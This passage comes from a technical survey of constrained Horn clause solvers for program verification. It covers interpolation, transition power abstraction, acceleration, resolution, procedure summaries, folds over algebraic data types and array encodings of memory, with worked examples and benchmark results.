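- **One iteration:** i₀ < n ∧ i₁ = i₀ + 1 ∧ s₁ = s₀ + 2
- **Violation:** i₁ ≥ n ∧ s₁ > 2n

An SMT solver finds that these constraints contradict each other, so the path is spurious. Craig interpolation then produces a predicate that explains the contradiction. Splitting the list after the first line gives two parts that share the variables n, i₀ and s₀. The first part implies s₀ ≤ 2i₀, while the second implies s₀ > 2i₀, because s₀ + 2 > 2n and n ≥ i₀ + 1. Eldarica therefore adds s ≤ 2i to its predicates. With the resulting three predicates, the abstract search finds no violation, and the invariant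 is the same one that Spacer found.

Rümmer explains that an inductive invariant would separate the two parts of a path wherever one cuts it, so each interpolant is a candidate invariant, although a loop iteration may not preserve it. The solver takes interpolants from proofs, which tend to include only the facts relevant to the contradiction, so many interpolants are more general than the path they came from.

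Some interpolants are of little use beyond the path they came from. In the example, i ≥ 0 ∧ s ≤ 0 also separates the two parts, but it is useless after the first iteration. A path with two iterations may then give i ≥ 1 ∧ s ≤ 2, the next one i ≥ 2 ∧ s ≤ 4, and so on, with each refinement removing one path and leaving a longer one. If the theory can express a solution to the clauses, the method of Rümmer and colleagues can succeed with the right predicates, but interpolation may never produce them.

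The choice of interpolants affects how many problems a solver proves safe. Weiser and colleagues ran Eldarica for up to 180 seconds on each of 1,406 problems with linear clauses over LIA, with and without a feature that steers interpolation towards more useful formulas. Eldarica proved 540 problems safe with the feature and 466 without it. It found 293 problems unsafe in both cases, which makes sense because a counterexample doesn't need a general lemma.

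Eldarica suits loops whose proofs need only a few facts, such as a flag and one or two bounds. Long counterexamples are a problem for Eldarica too, because it may have to refute every shorter path first.

### Golem: summaries of 2ᵏ steps

Golem contains several engines, and its most distinctive one uses transition power abstraction (TPA). TPA describes how a later state relates to an earlier one, rather than which states the loop can reach. The relation Tₖ holds between any two states at most 2ᵏ iterations apart, and possibly between others. T₀ is exact and covers zero or one iteration.

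*Split Transition Power Abstraction for Unbounded Safety* (Blicha, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2022) describes how Golem checks whether a bad state lies within 2ᵏ⁺¹ iterations. Golem looks for a start state, a halfway state and a bad state, with Tₖ linking each to the next. If no such states exist, interpolation yields a condition on the first and last state, which Golem adds to Tₖ₊₁. If Golem finds them, it checks each half the same way one level down, until it reaches single steps. When a half turns out to be impossible, Golem has derived a stricter relation and tries again.

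This way, the solver finds the overflow at 2³⁰ − 1 iterations in about 30 doublings instead of a billion steps. Each query stays small because it involves only three copies of the variables.

The relations can prove safety as well. Write i and s for the earlier values and i′ and s′ for the later ones, with n unchanged. One relation that covers the example is

s′ − s = 2(i′ − i) ∧ (i ≤ n → i′ ≤ n)

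The formula Golem learned doesn't mention k, and one more iteration preserves it, so it holds for runs of any length. Together with i = s = 0 at the start, it implies the assertion. If Golem had learned i′ − i ≤ 2ᵏ instead, the formula would have been true, but it would have changed at every level and never reached a fixed point.

Relations between two states can also be more awkward than ordinary invariants. For the loop that adds i to s, the invariant is s ≥ 0 ∧ i ≥ 0, while the relation Blicha and colleagues give, written in these variables, is i′ ≥ i ∧ (s′ ≥ s ∨ s′ ≥ s + i ∨ i ≠ 0). The original TPA rarely found relations that proved safety. Their improved version, split-TPA, keeps one relation for exactly 2ᵏ steps and another for fewer than 2ᵏ, which gives it more candidate relations and a stronger induction rule.

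They tested it on 54 loops with several phases, each in a safe and an unsafe version, and allowed five minutes per problem. A loop has several phases if its behaviour changes partway, like the loop from the first section in which x grows for 500 iterations and then stays constant.

| Solver | Unsafe versions solved | Safe versions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Golem, split-TPA | 37 | 19 |
| Golem, original TPA | 35 | 12 |
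| Spacer | 20 | 6 |
| GSpacer | 17 | 24 |
| Eldarica | 17 | 26 |

Doubling clearly helps to find bugs. For proofs, Eldarica and GSpacer did better overall, but split-TPA solved seven safe problems that none of the other solvers did. No solver proved half of the safe versions. These were hard loops from the competition benchmarks, so the results are better evidence about loops with phases than about loops in general.

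TPA works on one loop at a time. A translator can merge a program's loops into a single loop with a variable that records the current location, but this hides the program's structure and makes each step more complicated.

### LoAT: closed forms

LoAT replaces repeated steps by a formula for any number of them. This is acceleration, the same idea that makes flat loops with octagonal constraints decidable, but LoAT uses it as one inference among others and so can try it on programs outside that class. From the step clause of the example it derives a new clause, with the closed form from the previous section:

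Inv(n, i, s) ∧ k ≥ 1 ∧ i + k ≤ n → Inv(n, i + k, s + 2k)

Applying the new clause once to the start clause covers every state after one or more iterations, and none of them is bad. Applying it again produces nothing new, so the search ends and the program is safe. In the overflow version, one application is enough to reach the violation.

Acceleration also works well on loops with several phases when each phase is simple. In the loop where x grows by two for 500 iterations and then stays constant, each phase has its own closed form. LoAT can find a counterexample in two large steps where other methods take a thousand small steps.

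Acceleration is harder when a loop has no convenient closed form. For example, k iterations of the loop that adds i to s turn s into s + k·i + k(k − 1)/2, which is outside LIA because it multiplies variables. If the loop body has branches that can alternate in any order, a closed form for each branch doesn't cover all the possible sequences. LoAT can also accelerate combinations of branches, but there may always be another combination left. Weiser and colleagues note that the method can prove safety but does not always terminate, and that it applies only to linear clauses, which excludes most recursive procedures.

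### Resolution and k-induction

The simplest method does not look for invariants at all. Constrained resolution takes a clause that concludes something about a predicate and a clause that has this predicate as a premise, sets their arguments equal, and merges them into one clause. From the start and step clauses of the example it derives

n ≥ 1 → Inv(n, 1, 2)

and then n ≥ 2 → Inv(n, 2, 4), and so on. This is forward resolution. Backward resolution begins with the query clause instead. Merging it with the step clause gives

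Inv(n, i, s) ∧ i = n − 1 ∧ s ≠ 2n − 2 → false

Weiser and colleagues proved in 2026 that these strategies correspond to symbolic execution, a standard bug-finding technique that runs a program on symbols standing for arbitrary inputs. Forward resolution matches symbolic execution from the start of the program, and backward resolution matches it in reverse from the failing assertion. Backward resolution is also a version of the procedure that runs Prolog programs. In both directions, the search eventually finds every counterexample, provided it doesn't postpone any branch forever.

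Resolution can also prove safety if the solver discards clauses that follow from ones it already has and eventually derives no new ones. On the s = 2n loop, it keeps deriving new clauses forever. For every k, forward resolution produces i = k ∧ s = 2k, and backward resolution produces i = n − k ∧ s ≠ 2n − 2k. Eldarica and Spacer get stuck in almost the same chains when they choose poor lemmas, but resolution always does because it has no step that generalises.

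Backward resolution works well on other loops. In an example from Weiser and colleagues, x starts at an arbitrary value x₀, and the iterations alternately add 2 and subtract 1, with a flag b tracking which comes next. The assertion is x ≥ x₀. Ordinary induction fails because the assertion alone allows x to equal x₀ just before a subtraction. Backward resolution derives the extra requirement that x ≥ x₀ + 1 whenever the next iteration subtracts. One step further back, it derives only requirements that already follow from x ≥ x₀, so it stops with a proof, whereas forward resolution lists new values of x forever.

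This proof is an instance of k-induction, in which the induction step may assume that the last k states were all safe, not just the last one. Here k = 2 is enough, but no k is enough for the s = 2n loop, because a run can start k iterations before the end with a wrong value of s and stay safe until the loop exits. Weiser and colleagues showed that backward resolution generalises k-induction and also covers nonlinear clauses, for which they knew of no general formulation of k-induction.

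They implemented both directions in Eldarica. On the 1,406 linear LIA problems, forward resolution found 282 of the unsafe ones and backward resolution found 262, compared with 293 for predicate abstraction. Both directions were much weaker at proving problems safe. Forward resolution proved 151 and backward resolution 195, compared with 540 for predicate abstraction, though forward resolution proved 20 that no other configuration could. The implementation discards only exact duplicates, so a better check for redundant clauses might raise these numbers.

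The results are quite different for the category of 1,738 problems with integers and arrays, including nonlinear clauses. Backward resolution proved 955 of them safe, and predicate abstraction proved 1,029. Those 955 problems have proofs that need no generalisation. A high success rate can therefore mean that a benchmark set contains few loops with difficult invariants.

### Why portfolios help

The methods get stuck on different loops, so it makes sense to run a portfolio: several solvers try the same problem, in parallel or one after another, and the first answer is used. Golem offers this within one tool. Its description in *CHC-COMP 2023* (2024) includes a command that selects three engines together: its own version of Spacer, an interpolation-based engine, and split-TPA.

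Dobos-Kovács, Bajczi and Vörös (2025) took a more unusual approach in *A Portfolio-Based Solver for Constrained Horn Clauses*. Their tool, CHCVerif, translates the clauses back into a C program and runs existing C verifiers on it. They chose the verifiers by testing them on competition benchmarks and compared the results with those of CHC solvers.

This did not work very well for LIA. The individual C verifiers solved around 100 of 557 problems, while the CHC solvers solved roughly 300 to 400. CHCVerif must also rule out overflow in the C program before accepting an answer, and many of these checks do not finish.

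Bit-vectors need no such check, and the approach was useful for them. Eldarica solved 263 of 396 problems. The C verifier CPAchecker solved fewer, but it gave answers for 23 problems, 13 safe and 10 unsafe, that none of the CHC solvers in the comparison had solved. Nobody has confirmed those 23 answers, although CPAchecker gave no wrong answers where its answers could be compared.

A portfolio that takes the first answer may take a wrong one. On the C programs generated from linear LIA clauses, the verifier Bubaak returned 115 correct "safe" verdicts and 18 wrong ones before any check for overflow. Dobos-Kovács and colleagues still included it for LIA, with the overflow check applied afterward. For bit-vectors, they chose three verifiers that gave no wrong verdicts in their tests. A portfolio of CHC solvers can guard against wrong "sat" answers better by checking each solution with an SMT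 solver before accepting it.

A portfolio also can't help with a safe program that has no invariant in LIA, because every solver in it that looks for one will time out.

### Which loops usually succeed

These mechanisms suggest that the shape of an invariant, written out by hand, roughly predicts whether a solver will find it. Solvers are most likely to succeed when the loop has a few integer variables that change by constants and the invariant is a short conjunction of linear inequalities with small coefficients. For a loop that scans an array with an index i from 0 to n − 1, the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n is enough to prove that accesses stay in bounds. Both inequalities appear almost literally in the loop's first assignment and exit condition, so even a solver that generalises poorly is likely to find them. The s = 2n loop is a little harder because its invariant relates two variables that the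 program updates separately.

Nested loops can go either way. This one fills an array of 8n elements:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    j = 0
    while j < 8:
        a[8*i + j] = 0
        j += 1
    i += 1
```

The index is in bounds if 8i + j < 8n, which follows from i ≤ n − 1 and j ≤ 7. The inner loop never changes or tests i, but its invariant must still include i < n, because the obligation arises inside that loop. The solver has to discover that the invariant needs this fact, which is usually feasible because all the inequalities are simple. If the width is a variable m instead of 8, the index becomes m·i + j, which is nonlinear, so the obligation is no longer in LIA even though a person would prove it the same way.

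When a loop has phases, its invariant is a disjunction. For the loop in which x grows by two for 500 iterations, the invariant is x = 2i up to i = 500 and x = 1,000 afterwards. A short path ends before the second phase, so an interpolant from it contains no information about that phase. Large constants have a similar effect even without phases, as in the loop with a ≥ 100. For these loops, TPA and acceleration have the best chance of finding a bug, and acceleration can also find a proof if each phase has a linear closed form.

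Invariants are hardest to find for loops that mix arithmetic with bitwise operations, and for loops that accumulate products or sums of changing values when the assertion depends on the exact result. Branches cause no trouble if every branch preserves the same inequality, but they make the search much harder when the invariant has to encode which branch ran in earlier iterations.

None of this predicts the outcome for a single loop with certainty. In the example with four counters, V K and colleagues replaced the line that sets b and d to zero with an equivalent one that copies a and c, which are also zero at that point. This changed the SMT solver's proofs and the interpolants Spacer got from them, and Spacer then easily solved a problem on which it had run forever.

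## Recursion and recursive data types

A CHC solver handles a recursive procedure much as it handles a loop. It looks for a procedure summary, which relates the inputs of a call to its outputs, instead of an invariant. The Fibonacci function is a small example:

```
def fib(n):
    if n == 0: return 0
    if n == 1: return 1
    return fib(n-1) + fib(n-2)
```

Suppose the obligation is that fib(n) ≥ n − 1 for every n ≥ 0. One unknown predicate F(n, r) is enough, meaning that a call with input n can return r:

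- **Zero:** F(0, 0)
- **One:** F(1, 1)
- **Recursion:** n ≠ 0 ∧ n ≠ 1 ∧ F(n − 1, a) ∧ F(n − 2, b) → F(n, a + b)
- **Query:** n ≥ 0 ∧ F(n, r) ∧ r < n − 1 → false

The recursion clause is nonlinear because the result depends on two calls. Each call needs its own derivation, so derivations are trees. For instance, F(2, 1) follows from F(1, 1) and F(0, 0). If the assertion were fib(n) ≥ n, this tree with the query clause on top would be a counterexample, because fib(2) is 1. The tree for fib(30) contains 2,692,537 calls but only 31 different facts, so a solver that stores the facts it has derived can avoid almost all of the work.

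The assertion r ≥ n − 1 is true of every call but is not inductive. If it were all the solver knew, the two calls would give a ≥ n − 2 and b ≥ n − 3, so a + b ≥ 2n − 5, which guarantees n − 1 only when n ≥ 4. At n = 2, the values a = 0 and b = −1 satisfy both bounds, but their sum is −1 and the assertion needs 1. Adding r ≥ 0 raises the lowest possible sum at n = 2 to 0, which is still too small. This summary works:

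n ≥ 0 ∧ r ≥ n − 1 ∧ r ≥ 0 ∧ (n ≥ 1 → r ≥ 1)

- **Zero:** With n = 0 and r = 0, the bounds are 0 ≥ −1 and 0 ≥ 0, and the last condition doesn't apply.
- **One:** With n = 1 and r = 1, the bounds are 1 ≥ 0, 1 ≥ 0 and 1 ≥ 1.
- **Recursion:** The call with n − 2 returned, so n − 2 ≥ 0 and n ≥ 2. The other call therefore had an input of at least 1, so a ≥ 1. Since b ≥ 0, the sum is at least 1. If n = 2, this is already n − 1. If n ≥ 3, then b ≥ 1 and a ≥ n − 2, so again a + b ≥ n − 1.
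- **Query:** r ≥ n − 1 contradicts r < n − 1.

The summary can exclude negative inputs because a call with a negative n never returns. The solver has to infer r ≥ 0, and r ≥ 1 for n ≥ 1, neither of which appears in the program or the assertion.

F describes only calls that return, so it is not enough to prove obligations inside the procedure. If the body read a[n], the index would have to be in bounds even if the call later ran forever. The encoding Rümmer uses therefore has a second unknown predicate, pre(n), which holds for every input a caller passes. To prove that fib(n) ≥ 2 for n ≥ 3, the clauses require pre to hold for every n ≥ 3. They also require that if pre holds for some n other than 0 and 1, it holds for n − 1 and n − 2. The solver finds the precondition pre(n) = (n ≥ 0), so nobody has to write it.

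### Interpolation on trees

For a loop, Eldarica takes interpolants from a path. For a recursive procedure, it takes them from a tree, which it cuts at every call. Consider an attempt to violate fib(n) ≥ n − 1 with a call whose two inner calls both return immediately. The constraints contradict each other, and one possible set of interpolants is:

| Node | Its own constraint | Interpolant |
|---|---|---|
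| First inner call | n₁ = 1 ∧ a = 1 | a ≥ 1 |
| Second inner call | n₂ = 0 ∧ b = 0 | b ≥ n₂ |
| Outer call | n₁ = n − 1 ∧ n₂ = n − 2 ∧ r = a + b | r ≥ n − 1 |
| Query | r < n − 1 | false |

Each node's interpolant follows from the node's constraint and the interpolants of the calls below it. It can refer only to the call's inputs and outputs, which are the values the call shares with the rest of the tree, so it has the form of a postcondition. Rümmer and colleagues observe that the tree corresponds to part of the program's call graph.

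Applied to every call to fib, the three candidates are r ≥ 1, r ≥ n and r ≥ n − 1. The first fails for n = 0 and the second for n = 2. The solver still has to restrict r ≥ 1 to inputs of at least 1, and it may not find that restriction from this tree alone. Interpolation therefore has the same weakness for recursion as for loops, because an interpolant can rule out one counterexample without generalising to others.

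Some methods are designed to get more from each round of refinement. *Disjunctive Interpolants for Horn-Clause Verification* (2013) describes trees that also contain alternatives, such as the three ways fib can return, so that one interpolation problem covers several executions. Rümmer notes that this form of interpolation has not been widely used.

### How Spacer summarises procedures

Spacer keeps two kinds of facts about each procedure (Komuravelli, Gurfinkel and Chaki, *SMT-based Model Checking for Recursive Programs*, 2014). A summary fact holds for every call within the current limit on nested calls, but may also allow results that no call produces. A reachability fact covers only results that real calls produce, but may miss some. For fib, r ≥ 0 is a summary fact and n = 2 ∧ r = 1 is a reachability fact. Spacer uses summary facts to rule out counterexamples, and reachability facts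 to step over a call without analysing its body again.

Their example, translated into Python, has three procedures:

```
def main(m): return dec(dec(half(m)))

def half(t):
    if t <= 0: return t
    return half(t - 2) + 1

def dec(d): return d - 1
```

The assertion is m ≥ 2r + 4, where r is the result of main(m). The proof goes like this:

1. Spacer looks for a call with m < 2r + 4. It has no facts about the other procedures yet, so it examines dec and records the reachability fact that dec(d) can return d − 1.
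2. This fact lets Spacer step over both calls to dec. If half returns x, then r = x − 2, and the assertion fails when m < 2x. The question for half is now whether an input t can give a result x with t < 2x. Without a recursive call, half returns t itself, and only for t ≤ 0, so t ≥ 2t. Spacer learns the summary fact t ≥ 2x.
3. A reachability fact can't prove safety because it may omit some results. Spacer therefore also learns a summary fact for dec, that the result is at most d − 1.
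4. The two summary facts imply the assertion, since r ≤ x − 2 and 2x ≤ m give 2r + 4 ≤ m.
5. Spacer checks that the facts hold at any depth. If half(t − 2) returns x′, then t − 2 ≥ 2x′, so t ≥ 2(x′ + 1), and x′ + 1 is what half(t) returns. This completes the proof.

When a clause contains several calls, Spacer tries to account for as many as possible with reachability facts and analyzes only the rest (Govind V K, 2024, *Towards Scalable Fully Automatic Program Verification*). Komuravelli and colleagues proved that, for any decidable theory, their procedure finds a counterexample if one exists, whereas the closest earlier algorithm could run forever on an unsafe program.

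### What summaries save and cost

With summaries, the solver can analyse each procedure separately. In the chain from the second section, each procedure up to f30 calls the previous one twice. If f0 adds 1 to its argument, then f1 adds 2, f2 adds 4, and so on, so 31 short summaries describe the whole program. A tool that unrolls the calls into a tree would need about a billion copies of f0. Summaries can't always save this much, because deciding recursion-free clauses over LIA is co-NEXPTIME-complete.

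For programs with only Boolean data, Komuravelli and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of steps proportional to N²·2²ᵏ, where N is the number of procedures and k is the largest number of inputs and outputs, combined, of any procedure. Each extra input or output multiplies the bound by four, so the number of values passed between procedures matters much more than the number of procedures. Global variables count too if the encoding passes them as arguments. A procedure that reads and writes five global flags has ten extra values, which raises the bound by a factor of about a million. This is a worst case, but a summary over many variables also gives the solver more irrelevant relationships to try.

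Komuravelli and colleagues ran Spacer on 799 C programs from a verification competition, with a 30-minute limit for each, and it settled 758. They then moved parts of the same programs into separate procedures in two ways, and Spacer settled 710 and 716. The split programs were somewhat harder to verify, plausibly because each new procedure needed its own summary.

Mutual recursion adds a further difficulty because neither procedure's summary can stand alone:

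```
def is_even(n): return True if n == 0 else is_odd(n-1)
def is_odd(n):  return False if n == 0 else is_even(n-1)
```

These procedures give linear clauses, since each body makes at most one call. But proving that is_even returns True for every even n ≥ 0 also requires a fact about is_odd, and each fact depends on the other. If the solver derives only that is_odd(1) is True, it can prove that is_even(2) is True, but it then needs is_odd(3) to prove is_even(4), and it can continue like this forever. It has to find the general statements about even and odd inputs together.

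### Why lists need recursive functions

An algebraic data type (ADT) is a type built from constructors. A list, for example, is either nil, the empty list, or cons(h, t), an element h followed by a list t. This procedure joins two lists:

```
def append(x, y):
    match x:
        case Nil():      return y
        case Cons(h, t): return Cons(h, append(t, y))
```

Suppose the obligation is that the length of the result is the sum of the lengths of x and y. Length is itself a recursive function, so the front end can translate it into clauses as well:

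- **Append, empty:** A(nil, y, y)
- **Append, step:** A(t, y, z) → A(cons(h, t), y, cons(h, z))
- **Length, empty:** Len(nil, 0)
- **Length, step:** Len(t, n) → Len(cons(h, t), n + 1)
- **Query:** A(x, y, z) ∧ Len(x, i) ∧ Len(y, j) ∧ Len(z, k) ∧ k ≠ i + j → false

The summary for append should state that the output's length is the sum of the input lengths, but the plain theory of ADTs can't express this. Its formulas can compare lists, test which constructor built a list, and take a list apart. Each formula does this a fixed number of times, so it can examine only a limited number of elements. Because append accepts lists of any length, its summary needs a recursive function.

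Recursive data types can make a trivial fact hard to prove. CHC solvers quickly show that recursively defined addition on integers satisfies m + n ≥ m when n ≥ 0. *Automated Catamorphism Synthesis for Solving Constrained Horn Clauses over Algebraic Data Types* (Katsura, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) states the same fact for natural numbers built from the constructors zero and successor, and Spacer failed to prove it.

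### Catamorphisms

Many useful functions on lists are catamorphisms, also called folds. A fold gives one value for nil and a rule that combines the head of a list with the value already computed for its tail:

| What the fold computes | Value for nil | Value for cons(h, t), if t has value v |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 | v + 1 |
| Sum | 0 | v + h |
| Occurrences of a number c | 0 | v + 1 if h = c, otherwise v |
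| Whether the list is sorted, and its first element | (true, ∞) | (s ∧ h ≤ f, h), where v = (s, f) |

Two lists have the same elements, counting repetitions, if the third fold gives both lists the same value for every c. Folds over trees work the same way, except that the rule for a node combines the values of several subtrees.

A fold can turn clauses about lists into clauses about integers. Katsura and colleagues replace nil by its value and cons by its rule. With the length fold, the clauses for append become:

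- y ≥ 0 → A(0, y, y)
- A(t, y, z) → A(t + 1, y, z + 1)
- Len(0, 0)
- Len(t, n) → Len(t + 1, n + 1)
- A(x, y, z) ∧ Len(x, i) ∧ Len(y, j) ∧ Len(z, k) ∧ k ≠ i + j → false

An ordinary CHC solver can find the solution A(x, y, z) = (z = x + y) and Len(x, n) = (n = x). Translated back, the summary for append is length(z) = length(x) + length(y). It satisfies the original clauses:

- **Append, empty:** length(y) = 0 + length(y).
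- **Append, step:** If length(z) = length(t) + length(y), adding an element to the front of both t and z adds 1 to each side.
- **Query:** Len gives i, j and k as the lengths of x, y and z, so k = i + j, which contradicts k ≠ i + j.

The condition y ≥ 0 is included because no list has a negative length. The solver doesn't need it for this assertion, but does need it to prove that the result is at least as long as x. For an arbitrary fold, the translation adds an unknown predicate that covers every number the fold can produce, and the solver has to find a definition for that predicate.

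Katsura and colleagues proved that every solution of the integer clauses gives a solution of the original ones. The reverse doesn't hold, because a fold discards information. The lists [1, 2] and [2, 1] have the same length, so the length fold isn't enough to prove that append(x, nil) = x.

### How Catalia finds a fold

The tool that Katsura and colleagues built, Catalia, finds the fold itself. It starts from a template with unknown whole numbers a, b, c and d. The value of nil is d, and the value of cons(h, t) is a·v + b·h + c, where v is the value of t. Length is the case a = c = 1 and b = d = 0. One possible run on append looks like this:

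1. Catalia begins with a fold that maps every list to 0. All lists now look the same, so Len assigns every length to each of them, and the integer clauses imply "false" with i = j = 0 and k = 1.
2. Catalia repeats this derivation with the original clauses. It would require nil = cons(h, nil), which is impossible, so the derivation is spurious. The fold must give these two lists different values.
3. An SMT solver proposes c = 1 and a = b = d = 0. This fold only distinguishes empty lists from non-empty ones, so another spurious derivation confuses a list of one element with a list of two.
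4. To separate those as well, the solver changes a to 1. The fold is now length, and the integer clauses have a solution.

Catalia first tries folds with coefficients from −1 to 1, then combines two or three of them, and then allows larger coefficients. Checking a proposed fold against all lists is hard, so Catalia tests it for a limited time and continues if it finds no fault. An incomplete check can't lead to a wrong proof, because the integer clauses still need a solution.

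Catalia sometimes finds folds that a programmer would not think of. In one example from Katsura and colleagues, a list consists of n pairs, each a number followed by the number one smaller. The obligation is that the sum of the elements in even positions, counting from zero, exceeds the sum of those in odd positions by n. Catalia can prove this with the fold that maps nil to 0 and cons(h, t) to h − v, where v is the fold's value for t. This fold alternately adds and subtracts the elements.

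The template has no conditions, so it can't express the folds for sortedness or for occurrences of c. It also can't express the last element of a list. The solver RInGen can handle some invariants about last elements, but not length. It looks for a model with finitely many values, which amounts to a tree automaton. A tree automaton is a machine that reads a data structure and ends in one of finitely many states. Two states are enough to track whether a list has an even number of elements, but no finite number of states is enough to count the elements in lists of any length. Maire and Genet (2025), in *Finding Regular Herbrand Models for CHCs using Answer Set Programming*, search for such automata with a different kind of solver. Their method finds a counterexample if the clauses are unsafe, and finds an automaton if one can describe exactly the facts the clauses imply.

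### Solving with recursive functions

When the specification already uses the function the invariant needs, the solver can keep that function in the clauses. Govind V K gives an example in which a counter i starts at the length of a list y. Each iteration removes an element from y and subtracts 1 from i, and the assertion is i ≥ 0. The invariant is i = length(y), but checking it requires induction because the solver must prove that lengths are never negative. Expanding the definition of length once gives length(y) = 1 + length(tail(y)), which leaves the same fact to prove for the tail. Checking a proposed invariant is undecidable in general when the formulas contain recursive functions.

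Govind V K, Shoham and Gurfinkel (2022), in *Solving constrained Horn clauses modulo algebraic data types and recursive functions*, represent each recursive function in two ways. Their solver, Racer, expands the function's definition a limited number of times and treats whatever remains as an uninterpreted function, which keeps each check decidable. It also adds clauses that represent the function as a predicate, such as Len, and looks for a summary of this predicate as it would for any other procedure. In the example, it finds that Len(y, j) implies j ≥ 0.

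Both parts are necessary. Suppose the assertion is that i = 0 when the list is empty, and the invariant records only i and the length j. Without length as a function, Len would have to mean exactly "j is the length of y", which no formula in the plain theory can define. Expanding the definition of length once instead shows that removing an element reduces j by 1 and that an empty list has j = 0, so the invariant i = j is enough. For append, one expansion shows that each recursive step adds 1 to the lengths of both x and the result.

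If a program is unsafe, Racer eventually finds a counterexample. But Racer doesn't invent recursive functions, so someone has to supply them. This requires no extra work for a function the specification already mentions, such as length. If the proof needs a function that is in neither the program nor its specification, a person or a language model has to propose it, and the obligation no longer counts as discharged automatically.

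Another approach removes the lists before solving. De Angelis, Pettorossi and Proietti (2022), in *Satisfiability of constrained Horn clauses on algebraic data types*, replace groups of predicates with new ones that don't mention the data structure. For append, A and the three Len conditions can become a single predicate over i, j and k, whose step clause adds 1 to i and k. Under certain conditions, the new clauses are safe exactly when the original ones are. Katsura and colleagues point out that the tool gives no solution to the original clauses, so there is nothing to check independently. Zavalia, Chernigovskaia and Fedyukovich (2023), in *Solving Constrained Horn Clauses over Algebraic Data Types*, instead pass the induction proofs to a separate theorem prover.

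### When the contents matter

Folds to integers can't describe the order of the elements in full. *Solvable Tuple Patterns and Their Applications to Program Verification* gives a way to infer such relationships from a few example runs. For append, suppose two runs give these lists:

| x | y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [1] | [2] | [1, 2] |
| [3, 4] | [5] | [3, 4, 5] |

In both rows the result begins with x. Removing x leaves [2] and [5], which are the values of y. The algorithm therefore produces the candidate "the result is x followed by y", which the solver checks against the clauses. The algorithm needs no examples of wrong results, which are harder to collect because they require running the program backwards from an error. An extension for reversed lists lets the solver CHoCoL handle a function that reverses one list onto the front of another, and two examples are again enough. Versions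 for sets and multisets ignore order, so they can express that two lists have the same elements.

Patterns and lengths also work well together. Let take(n, l) return the first n elements of l and drop(n, l) return the rest. The patterns show that the first result is a prefix of l and the second a suffix, but the two could overlap or leave a gap. An integer CHC solver shows that their lengths sum to the length of l, so joining them gives l. A combination of Catalia and CHoCoL won the ADT category of CHC-COMP in 2025.

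CHoCoL's method assumes that a list never changes after the program builds it. This suits functional programs, but in most Python, Java and C code, a procedure can modify a list while other variables still refer to it. The solver must then also track which variables refer to the same memory.

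## Memory as arrays and as a theory of heaps

Pointers raise two difficulties that integer variables don't. An assignment to i changes only i, so every fact about the other variables remains true. A write through one pointer can also change what another pointer reads:

```
*p = 5;
*q = 7;
assert(*p == 5);
```

The assertion holds unless p and q are aliases, meaning they hold the same address. The other difficulty is the number of memory cells. A procedure has a fixed number of variables, but an array or linked list can have any number of elements, and a useful invariant often has to cover all of them.

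### Arrays and regions

The standard encoding treats memory as an array from addresses to values, which the unknown predicates take as an argument like any other variable. The theory of arrays has two operations. The value that array m holds at p is select(m, p), and store(m, p, v) is a new array that holds v at p and agrees with m everywhere else. John McCarthy defined them in the 1960s with two read-over-write axioms:

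- p = q → select(store(m, p, v), q) = v
- p ≠ q → select(store(m, p, v), q) = select(m, q)

The program above becomes

m₁ = store(m₀, p, 5) ∧ m₂ = store(m₁, q, 7) → select(m₂, p) = 5

An SMT solver has to consider two cases. If p = q, the read returns 7 and the assertion fails. If p ≠ q, the second axiom reduces the read to a read from m₁, which returns 5. A read that follows many writes may need one such comparison per write. In a loop, the CHC solver must also find an invariant that implies which pointers differ, because this is rarely explicit in the program.

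A front end can settle some of these comparisons before solving begins. SeaHorn runs a pointer analysis and then encodes memory as several arrays that don't overlap, according to Esen and Rümmer (2022), in *TRICERA*. If the analysis shows that p and q never point to the same object, each gets its own array:

a₁ = store(a₀, p, 5) ∧ b₁ = store(b₀, q, 7) → select(a₁, p) = 5

The write through q no longer affects the array that p reads, so the solver does not need to compare p and q. SeaHorn's bounded model checker splits memory in the same way. Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bounded Model Checking for LLVM* that this leaves the SMT solver with less reasoning to do about aliases.

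Splitting works well for a procedure that reads one buffer and writes another. It helps less with linked structures, because the front end creates a fixed number of regions but a list can have any number of nodes. Some region must therefore hold many nodes, and the aliasing problem returns inside that region.

### A loop that clears an array

This program sets the first n elements of an array to zero and then inspects an arbitrary one:

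```
i = 0
while i < n:
    a[i] = 0
    i += 1
assume 0 <= k < n
assert a[k] == 0
```

The obligation that a[i] stays in bounds doesn't depend on the array's contents, and the integer invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n from the earlier array scan is enough to prove it.

The final assertion does depend on the contents. With the array as an argument of the unknown predicate, the clauses are:

- **Start:** Inv(n, 0, a)
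- **Step:** Inv(n, i, a) ∧ i < n → Inv(n, i + 1, store(a, i, 0))
- **Query:** Inv(n, i, a) ∧ i ≥ n ∧ 0 ≤ k < n ∧ select(a, k) ≠ 0 → false

The natural invariant is that the loop has already cleared every cell below i:

∀j. 0 ≤ j < i → select(a, j) = 0

At the start, i = 0 and there is no such j. Each iteration writes 0 to cell i and does not change the cells below it, so the condition then holds up to i + 1. When the loop ends, k < n ≤ i, so cell k has been cleared.

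The invariant needs the quantifier because a quantifier-free formula can refer to only a fixed number of cells, such as a[0] and a[1], and n has no upper limit. But most solvers search for quantifier-free formulas. Rümmer attributes this to the wish to stay in a decidable language. Formulas that combine universal quantifiers, linear arithmetic and a predicate symbol can describe the run of a Turing machine, so even checking a proposed invariant is undecidable in general.

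In *An encoding of array verification problems into array-free Horn clauses*, Monniaux and Gonnord (2015) tried Spacer, Eldarica and Z3's older PDR engine on almost the same loop, which sets every element of an array to 42, and all three failed.

### Tracking one arbitrary cell

Monniaux and Gonnord's solution is to remove the array from the clauses and keep a single cell, without fixing which one. The predicate Inv(n, i, k, v) now means that cell k may hold v when execution reaches the top of the loop:

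- **Start:** 0 ≤ k < n → Inv(n, 0, k, v)
- **Write to another cell:** Inv(n, i, k, v) ∧ i < n ∧ k ≠ i → Inv(n, i + 1, k, v)
- **Write to this cell:** Inv(n, i, i, v) ∧ i < n → Inv(n, i + 1, i, 0)
- **Query:** Inv(n, i, k, v) ∧ i ≥ n ∧ 0 ≤ k < n ∧ v ≠ 0 → false

One solution is k < i → v = 0. It contains no quantifier or array, but it means the same as the quantified invariant because k can be any index. The three solvers that had failed on the loop with 42 solved this version quickly.

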